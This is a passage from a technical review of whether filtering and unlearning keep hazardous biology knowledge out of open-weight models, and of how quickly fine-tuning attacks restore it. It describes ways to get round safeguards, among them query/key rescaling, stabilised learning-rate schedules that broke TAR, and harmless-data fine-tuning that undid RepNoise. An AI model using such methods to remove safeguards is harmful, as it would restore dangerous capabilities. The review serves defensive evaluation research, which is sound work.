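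Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for habits. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune than models trained on unfiltered data. They speculate that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them, whereas a model can learn rudeness or compliance from almost any text.

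### How rescaling changes speed without changing outputs

Rosati and colleagues dispute the link between stored information and recovery speed. They point out that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same outputs, and that gradient descent doesn't move equally fast from all of them.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let the input $x$ be 1 or −1, let the output be $abx$, and let the wanted output be $x$ itself, so that the model is right when $ab = 1$. The loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. One small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the product by approximately

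$$\Delta(ab) \approx \eta\,(1-ab)\,(a^2+b^2)$$

The outputs depend only on the product $ab$, but the speed of learning also depends on $a^2+b^2$. With $a = b = 0.5$, the product is 0.25 and the sum of squares is 0.5. Multiplying $a$ by 8 and dividing $b$ by 8 gives $a = 4$ and $b = 0.0625$. The product is still 0.25, so testing the outputs cannot distinguish the two copies. But the sum of squares rises to about 16, so the second copy initially learns about 32 times as fast. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first copy takes about 165 steps to reduce the loss to 0.005, and the second takes 12.

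With only two weights, an attacker could get the same gain by raising the learning rate about fourteenfold. This is harder in a large model, where all weights normally share one learning rate and a rate high enough for the slow weights may ruin the rest. Rosati and colleagues show that, in general, if someone multiplies one group of weights by $\alpha$ and divides its partner group by $\alpha$, plain gradient descent behaves as though the original model had a learning rate $\alpha^2$ times smaller for the first group and $\alpha^2$ times larger for the second.

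Language models contain many such pairs. An attention head determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. In each head, one matrix produces a query from the current token, and another produces a key from each earlier token. The model uses only the product of query and key, so multiplying every query matrix by 8 and dividing every key matrix by 8 leaves the result unchanged. Anyone with the weights can do this in one pass through the file, without data or training.

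### The filtered and unfiltered models over 293 steps

Rosati and colleagues applied this to the *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned the strictly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on WMDP-Bio questions, both as released and after rescaling, and held out 100 questions from training. The table shows the median number of steps to 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the average accuracy after 293 steps with its standard deviation over three seeds.

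| Model | Queries multiplied by | Steps to 60% | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9 ± 1.8% | 60.0 ± 2.2% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5 ± 5.0% | 45.3 ± 4.1% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3 ± 4.4% | 54.0 ± 5.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5 ± 7.6% | 42.7 ± 5.4% |

The last row is a counterexample to the premise that stored knowledge returns quickly. The rescaled unfiltered model was trained on all the biology text and gave the same answers as the original, yet it took longer to reach 60% than the filtered model. An auditor who compared only these two would wrongly conclude that the unfiltered model lacked the knowledge.

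The third row bears on the developer's hope that missing knowledge returns slowly. After rescaling, the filtered model matched its unfiltered twin on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues therefore suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can choose the scaling. This goes beyond what the experiment shows, because they sped up only the filtered model. Under their own theory, the comparison should be between the fastest versions of each model that an attacker could easily reach, and a multiplier of 8 might speed up the unfiltered model too.

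On the 100 held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind, an average of six answers. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the test can't show whether the model had caught up. The unscaled filtered model scored 45.3%, no better than always choosing the longest option, so it may have learned very little biology in 293 steps.

The two groups also set their models different tasks. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text and tested on questions, so their models had to learn facts in one form and use them in another. Rosati and colleagues trained on questions in the same format as the test, for about 1/34 as many steps. If a question takes roughly 100 tokens, their attack used about 120,000 tokens, less than 1/2,000 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that is ahead over the first few hundred steps may not be ahead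 after 10,000.

All four conditions used plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, and the formula for the effect of rescaling is exact only for that method. Most attackers would use an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight based on its recent gradients, partly compensating for differences in scale. Rosati and colleagues say other optimizers need their own analysis.

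The formula also doesn't predict which multiplier will help. In terms of the original weights, multiplying the queries by 8 makes the key matrices learn 64 times as fast, while multiplying them by 1/24 makes the query matrices learn 576 times as fast. Both changes speed up one set of matrices and slow down the other, but only the first helped. Steps 576 times larger may have overshot, which would fit the wide spread between seeds in the last row. If so, a lower learning rate might have removed some of the delay.

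The experiment therefore shows that slow recovery does not always mean the knowledge is missing. It does not settle the claim in *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered model would still be harder to attack after thousands of well-tuned steps.

### Nothing stored, and recovery in one step

Rosati and colleagues also constructed a model that stores nothing about a task and learns it in one step. The input $X$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the label $Y$ equals $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so the output is always 0. The mutual information between the output and the label is therefore zero, and even a perfect decoder could only guess the label.

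The loss on any set of examples is

$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

because $X^2$ is always 1. At $a = 0$ the gradient is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight to

$$a = 0-1\times(-1)=1$$

and the loss is zero. The recovery time is one step for any threshold below 0.5. Since the released weight is always 0, it also carries no information about any dangerous training examples the developer left out, so the example applies to filtering as well as unlearning.

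The amount of stored information does not by itself determine how quickly a model recovers. In the two-weight model, two releases behave identically and carry no information about the label, yet one recovers in a single step and the other never recovers. The first has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so its output is always 0, and one step with a learning rate of 1 gives $a = 1$ and a perfect model. The second has $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, so its output is also always 0, but both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. An unlearning method that only pushes the output towards zero could produce either release.

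One-step recovery is possible here because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. This case resembles a skill for which a model has most of the components, but is a poor analogy for an arbitrary fact, such as a date, because no rescaling can make a model produce a date that neither its weights nor the fine-tuning data contain. In Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts, a rise in accuracy therefore still shows that the model had stored the facts, provided that a control never trained on them doesn't show the same rise. If accuracy doesn't rise, the facts may be missing, or gradient descent may just be slow to reach them.

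### Everything stored, and recovery as slow as if nothing were

The order of training can hide knowledge without removing it. Rosati and colleagues demonstrate this with their one-weight model, which outputs its weight $\theta$ whatever the input. The weight starts at 0, and training lasts $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. In one of the steps, at position $i$ counting from 0, the target is a dangerous label $Y$, which is either 1 or −1. In all the others the target is 0. The final weight is

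$$\theta=\eta\,(1-\eta)^{T-i-1}\,Y$$

Each harmless step after the dangerous one shrinks the weight $\theta$ but never changes its sign, so anyone who reads the sign can determine $Y$ with certainty, no matter how early the dangerous example came.

Suppose $T$ is 20 and $\eta$ is 0.5. If the dangerous example comes last, the final weight is 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the weight is about one millionth. An attacker then fine-tunes on the dangerous example with a learning rate of 0.1 and stops at a loss of 0.05. Recovery takes 5 steps if the example came last and 11 if it came first. A model that never saw the example also takes 11. Both models that saw the example store its label, but recovery time doesn't distinguish the one that saw it first from the one that never saw it.

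Rosati and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real network, a language model with 160 million parameters. They trained it on general text and placed a block of training on a target task at different points in the run. The model tended to relearn news classification faster when the block had come later, and relearning time dropped sharply when the block was near the end. The drop was smaller for a text-generation task. They didn't measure how much information the weights held, so only the toy model shows that relearning speed can change while the stored information stays constant.

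Slow recovery may not show that filtering kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, because a developer could get a slow recovery curve from an unfiltered model by training it on enough harmless text after the dangerous material. Anyone who found a better way than fine-tuning to extract the knowledge might then be able to get it.

### A scrubbed model slower than an untaught one

Slow recovery is not a reliable sign of absence, because a model that once had a capability can relearn it more slowly than a similar model that never had it. Rosati and colleagues found this in BERT-Tiny, the language model whose recovery times varied so much between seeds. They had taught it to classify news articles, then tried to remove its ability to tell two of the topics apart by training its internal activations on those topics to resemble its activations on others. Accuracy on the two topics fell from 91.7%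 to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

| Starting point | Average steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Never taught to classify news | 75 ± 5 |
| Taught, then scrubbed | 252 ± 67 |
| Random weights, no pretraining | more than 1,000 |

The scrubbed model took more than three times as long to fine-tune as the untaught one. Without that comparison, a tester would probably have concluded that scrubbing had removed the knowledge.

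The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scrubbed model still scored 96.3% on the topics it was meant to keep, while the untaught one scored 34.1%. Keeping those topics intact may have made it harder for the scrubbed model to learn the others. The scrubbing may also have removed a lot of information, since simple decoders trained on the scrubbed model's final layer recovered slightly less about the two topics than decoders trained on a random network did. The case shows that damage can slow relearning, but it isn't a clear example of knowledge that stayed in the model and returned slowly.

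Rescaling then removed most of the delay. For one seed, the scrubbed model needed 280 steps and a rescaled copy needed 25. Rosati and colleagues made the copy by multiplying the model's queries by 32 and dividing its keys by 32, and they confirmed that the outputs hadn't changed. They used the same batches for both versions and reported the best of three learning rates, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one on *Deep Ignorance*. Both versions did best at the highest rate, however, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't rescale the untaught model, which needed 75 steps, so the rescaled copy's faster result doesn't show that the scrubbed model had kept the knowledge.

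*UNO* found the same pattern in image generators, though only on one of two datasets. After retraining, every unlearned model produced fewer forgotten handwritten digits than the never-trained control, but on photographs of faces, every one produced more of the forgotten attribute. Each result comes from a single run, but an unlearned model can evidently produce either more or less of the forgotten content than the control.

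### Missing data and quick relearning in a genomic model

Filtering can also fail to slow recovery in a model of practical interest. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on them, which seemed to confirm that it lacked the knowledge. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the missing sequences and evaluated it on others, using a set of tests they call BioRiskEval.

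One test measures perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the real sequence. Two experiments fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species of a viral genus, then measured perplexity on the omitted species. Within 50 steps, perplexity fell to the level of harmless sequences like those in Evo 2's original training data. This took 0.72 hours on one H100, or about $2 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

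The researchers then left out a genus from each of two viral families. In one family, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning reduced perplexity on the missing genus by about 20%, but it did not reach the harmless baseline. In the other, 2,000 steps produced no significant decrease. Related species have similar genomes, so the model can learn most of what it needs for all of them by training on a few, but a more distant genus has less in common with them.

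The filter had kept all of these viruses out of the training data, yet 50 steps of fine-tuning closed the gap, so the quick recovery on missing species is probably fast new learning. *Deep Ignorance* and BioRiskEval are compatible if recovery depends on how far the attacker's data generalise. A model can learn the structure of related viruses from a few viral genomes, but it learns little about one laboratory technique from a page about another.

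Low perplexity doesn't make a model useful to an attacker, so Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts the effects of mutations on a virus. They correlated its ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps, which took about 29 hours on one H100. That is close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such filtering, but is still weak.

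Without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, a linear probe trained on its internal activations predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the model trained without filtering. Some of the knowledge came from the labelled measurements used to train the probe, but general training on other organisms had evidently given Evo 2 features that also describe viruses. Its low score before fine-tuning was therefore a poor indicator of how much it had left to learn.

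### Distance between the old and new weights

Since recovery speed is an unreliable sign of removal, some researchers look for evidence in the weights instead. If unlearning barely changes a model's weights, another small change could presumably restore the old knowledge. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using small image classifiers. Retraining these from scratch without the forgotten images takes little compute, and the retrained models give an exact standard for complete removal.

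In one experiment, classifiers were made to forget 500 unusual images, then fine-tuned only on images they were supposed to keep. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch stayed near 50% under the same fine-tuning. Using unusual images was important because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not that picture was in its training data.

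The methods that best resisted recovery had moved the weights furthest, measured by the straight-line distance between the old and new weights. Siddiqui and colleagues also measured accuracy along that line. It collapsed partway for the retrained classifier and the more resistant unlearned ones, but stayed high throughout for the vulnerable ones. Distance predicted resistance better than accuracy along the line did.

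They then designed methods to increase the distance, including one that adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retained images. Classifiers made with these methods resisted relearning much better than those made with earlier methods, but the most resistant were the least accurate on new images. The noise damages everything the model has learned, and the repair restores only part of what the developer wanted to keep.

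Distance predicts much less in language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 unlearned models from two sizes of Llama 3.2. The distance the weights had moved had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the amount of forgotten material that returned, where −1 would mean that distance predicted resistance perfectly. In the smaller model, RMU and NPO had moved the weights almost equally far (0.77 and 0.75), yet the score for forgotten material rose by 0.64 for RMU and 0.21 for NPO.

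Chen and colleagues propose a measure of which weights unlearning changed. It is high when these are mainly weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for the rest. Its correlation was −0.78, and −0.74 after they left out the models made with their own unlearning method, whereas the correlation for distance fell to −0.10. The measure works because, in a single layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so a weight whose input is inactive during fine-tuning doesn't move. If unlearning changed only weights whose inputs are inactive on harmless text, fine-tuning on that text can't reverse it. The protection weakens when the attacker also has some of the forgotten text, which makes those inputs active again. The correlations above come from these stronger attacks, so the measure still had some predictive power against them.

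*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found the opposite correlation. Among its 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, those whose internal structure had changed more on the forgotten material recovered more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This may be partly because versions that unlearning had hardly altered had nothing to regain. A measure of change therefore has to account for how much the model forgot.

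Straight-line distance also depends on how the weights are scaled. In the two-weight example, moving from $a = b = 0.5$ to $a = 4$ and $b = 0.0625$ covers a distance of about 3.5 without changing any output. A developer could rescale the weights this way to get a reassuring number, so distance isn't proof of removal unless someone first puts both models on a common scale.

### What a guarantee of slow recovery would need

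Ideally, a developer would publish a number of steps below which no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Rosati and colleagues show that if such a guarantee depends only on a property that rescaling leaves unchanged, such as the information a model stores, it must hold for every rescaled copy, including the one that takes the fewest steps to attack. For the scrubbed BERT-Tiny model, the guarantee could therefore be at most 25 steps, even though the released copy took 280. A guarantee covering all models that store no information can't exceed one step, because the model that outputs $aX$ needs only one.

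Developers can also make a model relearn slowly by shaping the curvature of its loss, meaning how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent becomes unstable unless the learning rate stays below 0.002, and at that rate each step covers only 0.2% of the remaining distance in the flatter direction, so covering 90% of the original distance takes about 1,150 steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a single step would be enough. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* is meant to create this kind of imbalance by repeatedly mixing a trained model's weights with random ones until they resemble those of an untrained network. The mixing also destroys knowledge, so slow relearning afterwards could result from either the curvature or the lost knowledge.

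An attacker can undo the delay in the curvature example by using a separate learning rate for each direction, or by rescaling the weights before training. Finding the right directions may be hard in a model with billions of weights, but a guarantee has to cover an attacker who finds them. Rosati and colleagues say the guarantees in their earlier work on curvature hold only under specified assumptions about the attack. One of those earlier papers, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), presents impossibility results for this approach and recommends research on cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture instead.

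Rosati and colleagues do prove a bound on recovery time, but it runs in the wrong direction for a developer. Suppose the excess loss, meaning the loss above its lowest possible value, starts at $\Delta_0$, and the conditions of their proof hold throughout the attack. Then the number of steps that is enough to bring it down to $\delta$ is

$$T=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(\Delta_0/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\eta\mu)}\right\rceil$$

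where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ measures how much progress the gradient allows at the least favourable point along the way. If $\eta\mu$ is 0.01, cutting the excess loss tenfold takes at most 230 steps. This can show that a model is weak. To show that a model is strong, a proof would have to cap the progress an attacker could make at every step, for every permitted learning rate and scaling, while the model's internal features change during training. Rosati and colleagues name these as open problems.

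## Why a measured recovery time is an upper bound

Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, so developers rely on tests. Each test measures how long one attack protocol takes, but an attacker can choose any protocol. For an open release, the number that matters is therefore the worst-case recovery time over a whole family $\mathcal{F}$ of protocols:

$$\tau^{*}(\theta;\mathcal{F})=\min_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathcal{F}}\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

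The true recovery time is the shortest time in which any fine-tuning protocol recovers the capability, so the time taken by any successful attack is an upper bound on it. More testing can lower this bound, but can't establish that it has reached the true minimum while some protocols remain untried.

In an invented example, a developer attacks one model in five ways and counts the steps until it scores 60% on WMDP-Bio.

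| Attack, in order of testing | Recovery time | Shortest so far |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, biology papers | more than 5,000 steps | none |
| Low-rank, biology papers | 1,900 steps | 1,900 steps |
| All weights, papers, another learning-rate schedule | 2,400 steps | 1,900 steps |
| All weights, exam-style questions | 310 steps | 310 steps |
| All weights, harmless biology text | 650 steps | 310 steps |

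After the first test, the developer knows that the model withstood 5,000 steps of one fine-tuning protocol. This result doesn't set an upper bound on the number of steps the fastest attack needs, because the tested attack never succeeded. It doesn't set a lower bound either, because other attacks may be faster. After the fifth test, the developer knows that an attacker needs at most 310 steps, but a sixth protocol might need only 30.

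The median of the five times is 1,900 steps, about six times the shortest. If the developer added ten small variations on the first protocol that all failed, the median would rise above 5,000 steps, even though the model would be no safer.

A measured time can be shorter than the true recovery time only because of an error in the test, such as a lucky score that crosses the threshold. Evaluators can guard against this by repeating the fastest attack and testing the resulting model on more questions.

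Failed attacks still provide evidence about how many protocols would succeed. Suppose a tester draws protocols at random from a large family in which one in ten would succeed. The chance that 28 draws all fail is $0.9^{28}$, or about 5%, so 28 failures make it unlikely that much more than a tenth of the family works. But if a tenth does work, an attacker drawing from the same family would need only ten attempts on average. Real testers also tend to vary a single recipe, and if one version fails, the others probably will too, so these failures rule out less than independent ones would.

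*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares a claim with clearly stated limits to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise test every fine-tuning protocol on a short list, and the shortest time measured would be the exact minimum for that list. It would still be only an upper bound on the time an attacker needs, because the attacker can use a protocol that isn't on the list, which could be faster.

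### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of attacks on unlearned biology knowledge in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. A model released by another group brought the total to 65. Five of their eleven attacks searched for prompts to bring the knowledge back. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal activations, one deleted weights, and three fine-tuned it, one of them using only Wikipedia text.

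They compared the methods by an unlearning score:

$$\frac{(W_0-W)-(U_0-U)}{W_0-0.25}$$

$W_0$ and $W$ are the WMDP-Bio accuracies before and after unlearning. $U_0$ and $U$ measure general ability as a weighted average of scores on MMLU, AGIEval (a set of exam questions) and MT-Bench (a graded conversation test), with MT-Bench counting for half. A score of 1 means that the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy has dropped to the level of guessing and the model has lost no general ability. The table gives the best-scoring version for each method.

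| Method | Unlearning score | MT-Bench, out of 10 | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 7.8 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 7.6 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 7.6 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 7.8 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 6.8 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 7.1 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
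| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 7.1 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 1.3 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 1.2 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best tampering attack raised the score for representation rerouting by 40 points, while the best prompt raised it by 2. A tester who used only prompts would have thought the method almost unbreakable. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Within those limits, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points for every method that had preserved general ability. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

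The model defended with TAR, which simulates attacks during training, gained only 8 points on WMDP-Bio when attacked. But TAR had already lowered its WMDP-Bio score by 42 points and its general ability by 38, and Che and colleagues found that the model often struggled to write fluently. They therefore consider its resistance unremarkable.

They also asked whether the eleven attacks exploit separate weaknesses. For each model, they recorded how much each attack raised the WMDP-Bio score, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They then computed principal components, which are weighted combinations of the attacks that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. Had the attacks exploited eleven unrelated weaknesses, reaching that figure would have taken many more components. The first component mainly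 separated the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from the other nine.

This suggests that a tester could learn much of what all eleven attacks reveal by running a few well-chosen ones. But the 65 models all derive from one original, and 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs, so they may differ in fewer ways than 65 independently made models would. The analysis also can't reveal a weakness that none of the eleven attacks exploits.

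### Using fine-tuning to anticipate unseen prompts

Developers of closed models worry mainly about prompts that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering could predict how well such prompts would work. As stand-ins for future prompts, they used five prompt attacks that none of the models had been trained against.

Results from mild tampering, such as disturbing activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, predicted which models were more vulnerable to prompt attacks. In a regression with four predictors, adding these results to those from other prompt attacks modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual vulnerability, from 0.77 to 0.83.

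Harmful fine-tuning was more useful for setting a cautious limit. In 64 of 65 models, the better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks raised the score at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks, so a low score after harmful fine-tuning is some evidence that prompts won't recover the knowledge either.

For a stricter test, team members from the UK AI Security Institute ran a private prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, so the number of exceptions rose from one to five when the attack was unfamiliar. Longer fine-tuning might have removed some of these exceptions, since it was limited to 16 steps. Even so, this pattern has been observed in only one family of models, so a developer can't treat the fine-tuned score as a guaranteed upper bound on the scores future prompts could reach.

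### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR was the most ambitious attempt of its time to make recovery slow. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random directions. They then repeat a cycle of simulated attack and defence:

1. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
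2. It measures how well the attacked copy predicts hazardous text.
3. It changes the original model's weights in a direction that should make the same attack less successful.
4. In the same update, it keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

The weights $\theta$ that this process looks for minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

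The first term is small when attacked copies still lack the hazardous knowledge, and the second is small when the model keeps its other abilities. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights affects the result of all 64 attack steps would take too much computation, so the program treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

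The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, that loss exploded in the attacker's first few steps but was low again at later steps. Training the model to make the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, because it eventually thwarted the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguard survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning, in tests with up to 28 attacks and 5,000 steps. After the attacks, the defended model averaged 31.3% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. The defended model's accuracy on the MMLU subjects it was meant to keep had fallen from 67.3% to 54.9% before any attack. They acknowledged that the safeguard's resistance varied under low-rank fine-tuning.

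The average made that weakness easy to miss. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks applied the same approach to the same dataset with different settings. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, and both largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be about 31%, close to the published figure, but an attacker would choose one of the two that worked.

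Tamirisa and colleagues also say they added some of the attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR. This is a good way to improve a defence, but it means the final list includes attacks that TAR was revised to withstand. The failure of those attacks is weaker evidence that TAR would withstand attacks nobody had tried.

### What happened when others repeated the attacks

Qi and colleagues downloaded the defended model and ran three of the original attacks five times each, using the original code and changing only the random seed. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had restored the score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack broke the defence, restoring the score to more than 60%.

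Replacing the developers' own training program with a widely used one made the attacks succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues then examined the failed runs and found very large gradients in the first few steps, which probably changed the model so much that they damaged it. A learning-rate schedule that steadied the start of training restored most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR's resistance therefore seems to have depended heavily on unstable early steps, even though Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to protect the model beyond those steps.

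Fine-tuning only on the harmless material that TAR was meant to preserve also restored most of the WMDP-Bio score. Like the result Łucki and colleagues got by fine-tuning on ten harmless passages after RMU, this suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the model.

Without any fine-tuning, one earlier release of the model scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put each question in its usual chat format and let it answer freely. It scored about 25% under the standard method. The developers had meanwhile found biology text in the data they used to preserve harmless abilities, and they released a corrected model that passed this check. But that model often produced nonsense in response to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. Its MMLU score fell by only about 11 points, so a tester who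 used MMLU as the only control would have badly underestimated the damage.

Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, a defence that Domenic Rosati and others published in 2024. Its developers reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code presented the examples in the same order every time, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the worst run at two of the learning rates produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also largely undid the defence.

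Both defences may still make some attacks harder, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the original attacks on TAR still failed in some runs, so TAR would have stopped an attacker without the time or skill to try again. That is useful protection against careless or accidental tampering, but it is much weaker than the protection originally claimed against determined attackers.

### Searching for the best settings

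A fixed list of attacks can miss a defence's weak point if the settings are slightly wrong. *TamperBench* instead tries 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, using the results so far to choose the next combination. With 21 models and nine attacks, that comes to 7,560 attack runs.

Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. They include ordinary fine-tuning, a multilingual version, and three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with the tricks people use in jailbreak prompts. Two fine-tune on harmless data, to imitate a developer who accidentally weakens the safeguards. The last disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs.

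The benchmark measures whether models comply with harmful requests, so its results concern refusal training rather than missing knowledge, and it doesn't report recovery times. It is still useful for estimating a worst case because it tries multiple attacks on each model. No model withstood every attack, but the most damaging attack varied between models. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who had used only that attack would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven.

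The 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy stops the search from selecting a badly damaged model. Without it, the settings that produced the highest harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro accuracy seems a reasonable measure of damage from tampering. When it fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

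However, the limit compares each model with its own state just before the attack, so it doesn't count damage that the defence had already done. A fair comparison has to count that damage as well as any done by the attack. With TAR, the worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% without the defence.

The researchers also applied each of seven defences to three models and repeated the search. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. Because several of the defences had been designed for weaker attackers, the researchers then limited one attack's length and its share of harmful examples. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version, the score was still at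 least 0.82 with every defence in this comparison. A defence that works against a narrow range of attacks can therefore be nearly useless when that range is slightly wider.

Larger models were no harder to attack in a preliminary test. After low-rank fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. The search for the larger models used 30 trials instead of 40, so it probably didn't exaggerate their vulnerability.

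### Thousands of steps or several hundred

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent gap between developers' and outsiders' tests of defences. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other groups test the defences, the best results Casper and colleagues know of are only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Their comparison covers unlearning and other defences added after pretraining, so it leaves out the filtered models of *Deep Ignorance*.

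Part of the gap may come from measuring one figure in examples and the other in steps. If each step uses 32 examples, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps, which would agree with the outsiders' figure. *TamperBench* restates both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

TAR doesn't have this problem, because its developers stated their claim in steps. They reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues broke the defence in runs of 1,000 steps. For most other unlearning methods, the 16-step attacks by Che and colleagues put the upper bound far below several hundred steps.

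This gap can appear even when developers are honest. They have reason to stop searching when all the attacks they know of fail, whereas an outsider can stop as soon as one succeeds. Outsiders also attack a finished defence, so they can target its particular weakness when its developers can no longer change it. The outsiders' figure is still an upper bound, and it will fall if somebody finds a faster attack.

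Casper and colleagues add that even a defence that withstands thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars. Yet few developers of open-weight models report testing them with harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from such tests done before release.

### Reporting a recovery time

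A credible report needs results from testers who didn't build the defence. They should know how it works, because Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack on TAR by studying why other attacks had failed. They should also be free to change the training program, the data and the form of the questions. If they can only rerun the developer's tests, they will mostly learn whether the original results were due to chance.

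The report should state how hard the evaluators searched, including the kinds of attack, the number of runs and the computation used. A plot of the shortest recovery time found so far against the number of runs would help readers judge the result. If the line was still falling near the end, more searching would probably have found a shorter time. If the line had been flat for hundreds of runs, more of the same kind of search would probably have helped little, although a different kind might do better.

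Testers also need to try each promising attack with enough random seeds. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, three attempts will all fail about half the time, and it takes 14 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Failed runs also use the attacker's resources, so the budget should count every run.

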